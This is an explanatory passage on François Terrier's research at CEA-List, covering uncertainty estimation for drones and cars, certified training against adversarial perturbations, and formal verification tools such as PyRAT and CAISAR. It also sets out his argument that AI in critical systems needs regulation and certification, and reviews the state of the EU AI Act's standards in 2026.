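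The nine projects involve more than 50 research teams and plan to hire over 150 doctoral students. They cover frugal and embedded AI, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematics of AI. The three men chose the topics when generative AI was still a niche subject, which was a drawback of the early design. They later drafted two further calls that included generative AI, one for mathematicians and one for the humanities and social sciences.

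CNRS lists Terrier, Amini and Alahari as the current directors. PEPR IA scheduled a review of the nine projects for a meeting in Rennes from 22 to 24 June 2026, but the announcement contains no results, and no published assessment of the whole programme was found. A paper Terrier co-wrote on making neural networks resistant to attack is probably a product of the programme. The SAIF project partly funded the paper, and the grant code, ANR-23-PEIA-0006, suggests that SAIF belongs to PEPR IA.

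### Measuring uncertainty

Judging by his co-authors, Terrier's AI research grew largely out of his old department. Fabio Arnez of CEA-List is the first author of six of Terrier's ten works since 2020. Ansgar Radermacher, who had written about software components with Terrier since 2004, co-wrote all six. Huascar Espinoza, who co-wrote three of them, had worked on the railway safety language SOPHIA. Chokri Mraidha and Morayo Adedjouma, who joined them for a 2022 paper on the dependability of automated systems, also came from the modelling research.

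Like Terrier's 1987 work, the Arnez papers address how a program should represent uncertainty. In 1987, a human expert had to assign the uncertainty to each rule. A neural network has no such rules, so researchers must estimate the uncertainty from its behaviour.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the available methods. It distinguished uncertainty caused by noisy data, such as a blurred image, from uncertainty caused by insufficient training. More training examples can reduce only the second kind.

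The survey found that "deep ensembles" often gave the best estimates. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their answers. If each copy i gives a prediction μᵢ with a variance σᵢ², the total variance is:

σ² = average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ

The first term measures noise in the data, and the second measures disagreement between the copies. Suppose two copies steer a drone, each with a variance of 0.04. One outputs a command to move left at 1 m/s (−1) and the other to move right at 1 m/s (+1). The average command is 0 and the total variance is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, almost all of it from disagreement. Five copies need about five times the computing power and memory of one, which is a serious burden for a vehicle that must react immediately.

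*Improving Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Aerial Navigation by Incorporating Input Uncertainty* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2021) describes the researchers' first test of their own approach, in a simulated drone race. One network converted each camera image into a compact description, and a second converted that description into flight commands. To reflect the uncertainty in the image, the researchers sampled up to five versions of the description instead of the usual one, and gave each version to an ensemble of five control networks.

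The circular track had eight gates, so a perfect run of four laps passed 32. Every version achieved this when the gates were in their normal positions. When the researchers shifted the gates moderately, the original system passed 12 on average and the new one 20. With larger shifts, the averages were 7 and 17. Part of the gain came from the ensemble alone, which, with a single version of the description, passed 16 gates after moderate shifts and 10 after larger ones. The researchers warned that repeated sampling could be too slow for real-time use.

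In *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (2023), which they presented at a conference in 2022, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues then accounted for uncertainty about the image network as well. For each image, they ran that network 32 times with random parts switched off, which gave 160 flight predictions from the five control networks. They flew the drone three times on each of 12 altered tracks.

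The drone passed an average of 19.77 gates on the easier tracks with the full system, which included uncertainty at every stage, against 17.67 with the closest alternative. On the harder tracks, it passed 9.22 against 6. Arnez and colleagues described the difference as not significant. The full system's uncertainty estimates were less accurate than those of three of the four simpler systems, probably because its control networks had not been trained on such varied image descriptions.

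### From an uncertainty score to a safe fallback

The simplest way to use an uncertainty score is to set a threshold above which the vehicle brakes, hands control to a person or switches to a simpler program. Arnez and colleagues proposed a more elaborate design but did not build it. Monitors would check the sensors and each neural network's output. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, would combine the monitors' results into the probability of a critical event, and the system would weigh that probability by the event's severity. If the risk was too high, the system would override the neural networks' command and choose another behaviour.

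When the drone had no gate in view, its uncertainty rose, but it still turned clockwise and moved right, as in its training flights. A fallback could make it search for a gate instead.

A threshold works badly when the scores of safe and dangerous scenes overlap, as they did in the drone tests. A low threshold then causes false alarms, and a high one misses dangers. The average command can also be a poor choice, even if the uncertainty estimate is correct. With two gates in view, the drone's predictions had two peaks, one for each route. Averaging them can send the drone between the gates, like the command of 0 in the earlier example.

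A network can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. A well-calibrated network is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, but Arnez and colleagues noted that calibration no longer holds for inputs unlike the training data, when a fallback is most needed.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty* (2023), Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier tried to detect inputs unlike a network's training data. They tested their method on car-camera images, some taken through dirty lenses, using a network that labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on. They measured uncertainty inside the network because uncertainty in the final labels often raises false alarms or marks the wrong area. They ran each image 32 times with blocks of the network switched off, then calculated the entropy, or spread, of each internal value. A classifier learned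 which entropies were typical of clean and dirty lenses.

Some dirty images produced very low entropy, so an alarm that reacted only to high uncertainty would have missed them, but the classifier could use both extremes. It scored 0.946 on AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random dirty image as more anomalous than a random clean one. An older method, which measures how far an image lies from normal ones, scored 0.769. The researchers had only 280 images for training and 120 for validation, and both sets included images from dirty lenses, so the result does not show that the classifier would detect a different problem, such as fog.

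False alarms are also a bigger problem on the road than in this test, where half of the images were dirty. At the setting that caught 90% of dirty images, the detector wrongly flagged 16% of clean ones. If only 10 images in 1,000 were dirty, it would catch 9 of them and raise about 158 false alarms. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, so a real system would have to combine several images or require other evidence.

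*Latent Representation Entropy Density for Distribution Shift Detection* (Arnez, Montoya Vasquez and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to standard benchmarks in image classification, object detection and pixel labelling. The method performed about as well as the best existing ones and was faster and lighter than other Bayesian methods. According to Arnez and colleagues' project page, Confiance.ai funded both this paper and the one on dirty lenses.

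### Certified training

Two of Terrier's 2024 papers deal with attacks on AI systems. One, written with Pierre Jobic, Aurélien Mayoue and Sara Tucci Piergiovanni, studies attacks on federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. The attacks try to reconstruct that data from the training updates. The other, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024), is a joint study by Inria and CEA-List, with Terrier as fourth of five authors. France's defence innovation agency helped fund it.

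The second paper compares two ways to protect an image classifier from small, malicious changes to its input. In adversarial training, engineers attack the network during training so that it learns to resist. One-step attacks require little computation, but the network may learn to resist only those and lose nearly all its protection against stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Attacks with five or ten steps work better but take much longer.

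Certified training instead calculates limits on what any permitted attack could do. Suppose a tiny network calculates its margin in favour of the right answer from two pixels:

m = 2x₁ − x₂

With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, the margin is 0.7. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the worst case is 2(0.4) − 0.4 = 0.4. The margin stays positive, so no such attack can change the answer. If the limit is 0.3, the worst case is 2(0.2) − 0.6 = −0.2 and the proof fails. In a network with many layers the calculated ranges become too wide, so a proof can fail even when no successful attack exists.

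De Palma and colleagues tested whether certified training also improves resistance to actual attacks. One method they used multiplies the two training losses, which measure the network's error:

L = (L attack)^(1−α) × (L interval)^α

At α = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is "interval training", which uses only the calculated ranges. The table compares the two on a seven-layer network, showing the percentage of test images that the network still classified correctly under a strong set of attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 categories, and 24/255 means an attacker could change each colour value by up to 9.4% of its range.

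| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks with added noise | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Five-step attacks | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Ten-step attacks | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| Interval training | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |

Interval training did clearly better only against the largest changes on CIFAR-10. With it, the researchers could also prove that 16.6% of the images were safe from any attack of that size, while the same calculation could not prove any images safe for the networks trained on ten-step attacks. Still, even the best result at this level is poor, since a program that always gave the same answer would score 10%.

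The combined method prevented catastrophic overfitting in several settings, and so did ForwAbs, a technique from the same researchers that requires less computation. Neither beat multi-step training on CIFAR-100. Depth is another obstacle, as the interval loss at the start of training was more than 10 billion times as large on an 18-layer network as on the shallower ones. De Palma and colleagues concluded that current techniques have severe limitations on harder datasets and that the field needs better certified training algorithms.

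## His case for regulation and certification of AI

Terrier set out his position in *No Trust without regulation!*, a short paper for two invited talks in June and August 2023. He argues that industry can't rely on AI in critical systems unless someone can certify it, that certifiers need standards suited to AI, and that those standards need regulation behind them.

### From traceability to regulation

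The paper distinguishes whether people find a use of an AI system acceptable from whether engineers can certify the system for that use. Acceptability depends on fairness, transparency, effects on society and whether users can get an explanation. Certification depends on reliability, cybersecurity, robustness and traceability. People might reject a program that sorts job applications even if it works exactly as designed, and engineers might be unable to certify a driving aid that everyone likes. Terrier considers both questions necessary but gives priority to certification in critical systems. He thinks AI researchers neglect it, partly because they and safety engineers work in separate communities with different habits.

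His main argument is that engineers can trace any value in conventional critical software back to a requirement, but cannot do this for a neural network. In the cruise control that he and Gérard designed, for example, the number 50 comes from a sentence in the specification. A neural network gets its values from training, so no requirement explains why one connection has a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.41. The paper refers to "hyper-parameters", which usually means settings that engineers choose, such as the number of layers, but the argument applies more clearly to learned weights. Terrier sees a similar problem in rule-based AI, whose developers often collect rules without deriving them from requirements.

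Tests alone can't provide enough evidence for certification, because the possible inputs are too numerous and there is no good measure of how many of them a set of tests covers. Certifiers therefore need standards that specify what other evidence is sufficient. Terrier maintains that without regulation and standards, nobody can certify any level of safety, even for slightly critical systems.

This last step is the weakest. The paper gives no example of a system that failed certification because a law was missing, and industries can write standards without an AI law. Aviation has its own standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, and Airbus has based a certification approach on it. But aircraft makers want such a standard because they cannot legally sell uncertified aircraft, so the example supports a narrower claim, that some legal obligation must make certification worth the cost. CEA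 also has an interest in the matter, since it develops verification tools and sits on the European and international standards committees.

### Three situations for formal methods

Safety engineers often supplement tests with formal proofs. Terrier distinguishes three situations in AI by how precisely engineers can specify what the system should do.

Symbolic AI, like Terrier's 1987 expert system, consists of rules and constraints with exact meanings. Proofs are possible in principle, but the rules may be very numerous and poorly structured, and often nobody has specified what the whole system should do. Terrier recommends that developers and verification specialists work together from the start. CEA's tool for verifying symbolic AI is Colibri, a library for solving constraints. In *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, Chihani cites applications at the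 French nuclear safety institute IRSN and at NASA.

The second situation is a learned system with a formal specification. Terrier's example is ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its neural networks replace a large lookup table, so engineers know what the answers should be. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores the possible manoeuvres, with lower scores being better. One of the properties that researchers check is:

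distance ≥ 55,947.691 and own speed ≥ 1,145 and other speed ≤ 60 ⟹ score("clear of conflict") ≤ 1,500

When the other aircraft is about 17 km away and very slow, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit. A simulator can also serve as the specification if engineers trained the network on it.

In the third situation there is no specification. Nobody has a formula for "there is a pedestrian in this picture", so engineers can prove only that the answer stays the same under disturbances they have defined, such as a change in brightness. For a network f, an input x and a maximum disturbance ε, this property, called local robustness, is:

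for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

PyRAT, CEA's verification tool, handles both kinds of learned system. It passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once and calculates a range that is certain to contain every output (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024). As in certified training, a proof may fail because this range is too wide, even when the network meets the requirement.

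Suppose, for example, that x lies between −1 and 1 and the network calculates x − x. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2, so it can't prove that the output stays below 1.5. If PyRAT splits the range of x at 0, each half gives an output range from −1 to 1, and the proof succeeds. PyRAT can also use zonotopes, shapes that record which values depend on the same input, which give exactly 0 without splitting.

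CEA also tests networks without proving anything about them. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes AIMOS, which checks whether related inputs give related outputs. For example, if another aircraft approaches from the left instead of the right, the avoidance manoeuvre should be mirrored. Of 45 ACAS Xu networks supplied by Airbus, 42 were more than 95% stable in this test and the other three only 60% to 70%. The test can expose a weak network quickly, but it can't rule out errors in untested cases.

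### The mooring-line network

Terrier's industrial example is a network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. CEA studied it with the engineering company Technip Energies, and he reports that the work proved that the network met its specification within a defined operating range and that it was robust to realistic disturbances in its input data. CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) adds that the institute built PyRAT by adapting the principle behind Frama-C, its tool for checking C programs.

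The network is very small, with seven inputs, five outputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons, which makes about 1,600 adjustable values. Lemesle and colleagues checked four properties over large ranges of inputs. Zonotopes alone proved none of them. With repeated splitting of the inputs, PyRAT proved all four in 95 seconds, though the hardest took 10,113 analyses. An exact method, practical only for small networks, took 6.3 seconds.

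In 2022 Terrier co-wrote a workshop paper with Serge Durand, Augustin Lemesle, Zakaria Chihani and Caterina Urban on how to choose which input to split first. They used the mooring network as one of their tests. PyRAT estimates each input's importance by multiplying its influence on the property by the width of its range. An input with influence 2 and width 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with influence 0.5 and width 1 scores 0.5, so PyRAT splits the second. A poor choice can slow the analysis, because each split creates more cases to analyse.

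The proofs cover the network's calculations, not the sensors that supply its data. The published accounts do not list the four properties or indicate whether any platform uses the network. The case is therefore better evidence that such proofs are possible than that they made a platform safer.

### CAISAR and the limits of the provers

No verification tool suits every problem, so Terrier's paper also promotes CAISAR, a CEA platform that gives engineers access to many such tools. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *CAISAR* as a single place to state a problem and send it to suitable tools. By 2025, CAISAR could translate one specification language for nine verification tools, according to Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) in *The CAISAR Platform*. Terrier is not an author of either of these two CAISAR papers.

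Engineers write the ACAS Xu limit as 1,500, but the network works with rescaled numbers, in which the limit is about 3.991. Someone normally converts such values by hand, and a mistake would produce a valid proof of the wrong property. The CAISAR platform builds the conversion into the network it sends to the prover, so the engineer can write 1,500.

This convenience made proofs harder for PyRAT, which proved six of ten ACAS Xu properties in the rescaled form but only two in the engineers' units, and ran out of time on the rest. A Python version of another prover, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that should have had none. It also contradicted Marabou itself on a fourth, possibly because of rounding errors. A certifier therefore has to check that the prover is correct, as well as the network. Running several provers on the same question, as CAISAR allows, helps expose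 such errors.

Alberti and colleagues also tested properties that involve two networks, such as whether a compressed network gives nearly the same outputs as the original. All three provers reached the one-hour limit on that comparison, and two of them also reached it when one network fed its output into another.

Size is a problem even for a single network. The table gives the best results Lemesle and colleagues report for PyRAT on three sets of checks. "Disproved" means PyRAT found an input for which the property fails.

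| Network | Inputs | Checks | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring lines | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 138 | 47 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 3,072 | 100 | 32 | 12 | 56 |

The image classifier has 2.5 million adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards. The difficulty comes from neurons that pass on positive numbers but turn negative ones into 0. If a neuron's input could have either sign, an exact analysis may have to consider both cases. The mooring network has 75 such neurons, so the worst case is 2⁷⁵ combinations, or about 4 × 10²². Provers avoid most of these, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

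Certified training can make robustness easier to prove. In Confiance.ai, classifiers trained this way were 95% accurate on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and PyRAT proved their local robustness for more than 90% of the test images. This is much better than the CIFAR-100 result, but it applies only to small disturbances.

A more basic objection is that a robust answer can be wrong. A network that reported every mooring line as intact would be perfectly robust, because no disturbance could change its answer. Robustness proofs also cover only inputs close to the examples that engineers chose. A proof for 100 photographs of pedestrians does not cover a new photograph, such as one of a pedestrian in a costume the network has never seen. Terrier does not present robustness as proof of correctness, and he treats formal methods as one part of a process that also includes risk analysis, data quality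 and tests. The hardest decision in setting the standard is still how much robustness, combined with what other evidence, is enough.

Verification has spread to more industrial systems since his paper. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from Thales and the Swedish university KTH, used Marabou to measure how much disturbance a fault-detection system for satellites could tolerate. Airbus worked with CEA on a hybrid version of ACAS Xu that uses neural networks only under conditions where PyRAT has verified them. PyRAT came second in the 2024 international competition for verification tools, although CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* calls this a win. As of September 2025, its developers had only started work on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

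### The comparison with 1979

Terrier replies to sceptics that verification of AI is now at the stage software verification had reached in 1979. That year, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that "program verification is bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read, discuss and reuse it, whereas nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of a program. Formal methods nevertheless became part of certification in aviation, railways and nuclear power.

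The comparison holds well for the tools. Computers now check program proofs that people would find too tedious to read, and they can do the same for neural networks. Alberti and colleagues see the same progression, from tools that check simple properties to platforms that break large problems into smaller ones. They think machine learning has completed the first stage.

The argument from history holds less well for what the tools have to prove. Engineers can write down what a railway signal must do, and they can usually verify a large program one function at a time because each function has its own specification. The layers of an image network have no specifications of their own, and often the whole network has none either. Faster provers would help with ACAS Xu, which has a specification, but they would not supply a definition of a pedestrian. The history is therefore a good reason to expect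 progress in Terrier's second situation, but a much weaker one in the third. The earlier progress also took decades, and companies are already putting AI into products.

### Responsibility and the 2022 dialogue

Terrier had made his case in less technical terms on 11 June 2022, in a public conversation in Paris with Raphaël Granier de Cassagnac, a science fiction author who directs a chair on science and video games at the École polytechnique. CEA (2022) printed extracts in the last issue of its magazine, *Les Défis du CEA*.

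Granier de Cassagnac wanted a big red button for stopping a machine at any time. He asked who would be responsible if a self-driving car had to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a cyclist. Terrier answered that the AI Act placed responsibility on manufacturers and users. He said some large companies had lobbied for the AI alone to be responsible, which would have meant that nobody was. His answer simplifies the law, because the Act mainly assigns duties, such as assessing risks, while other laws determine who pays for damage.

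He also insisted that developers must qualify a system before anyone uses it, by checking the human labels in the training data and looking for unexpected patterns in what the system has learned. His example was a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud, which turned out to be biased against foreigners. He told the audience that Europe barred AI for risky uses from its market unless it had been qualified, but the AI Act was only a proposal at the time.

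Terrier suggested that people would worry less if they called machine learning "automatic correlation". He doubted that intelligence is only calculation and reason, and asked about its cognitive, emotional and psychological sides. Progress in AI does not settle this philosophical position, but he supported it by claiming that even the best chatbots failed in longer conversations because they had not properly understood the first questions. That claim is out of date, as current chatbots can follow long conversations, refer back to earlier questions correctly, and carry out long tasks on their own.

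### The AI Act and its standards in late 2026

The European Union has since tried the sequence Terrier recommended of law, then standards, then certification. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in products and critical infrastructure as high-risk, a category that covers many of the industrial systems he writes about. A high-risk system that conforms to a "harmonised" standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that standard covers.

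The standards are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026, in a package that the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release presents as simplification. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The ban on unqualified systems that Terrier described in 2022 is therefore not yet in force.

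The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It governs how a company organises its work, so it does not specify what Terrier asks for, which is evidence that would show a particular network is safe. The other standards are still in development. On 27 November the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission to make that process more open.

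These delays support Terrier's view that certification depends on standards, since legislators postponed the duties partly because the standards were missing. They also expose a weakness in his argument, because a law can require evidence before engineers have agreed on how to produce it. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only delayed the problem. If she is right, the requirements themselves would need to change, and better standards would not be enough.

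Terrier's paper does not discuss general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, although the final Act has a chapter on them. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, but following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. Most uses of a chatbot would fall into the third situation in Terrier's scheme, since nobody can formally specify a good answer to every question. Even robustness would be hard to define precisely enough to prove, because changing one word in a question can rightly change the answer.
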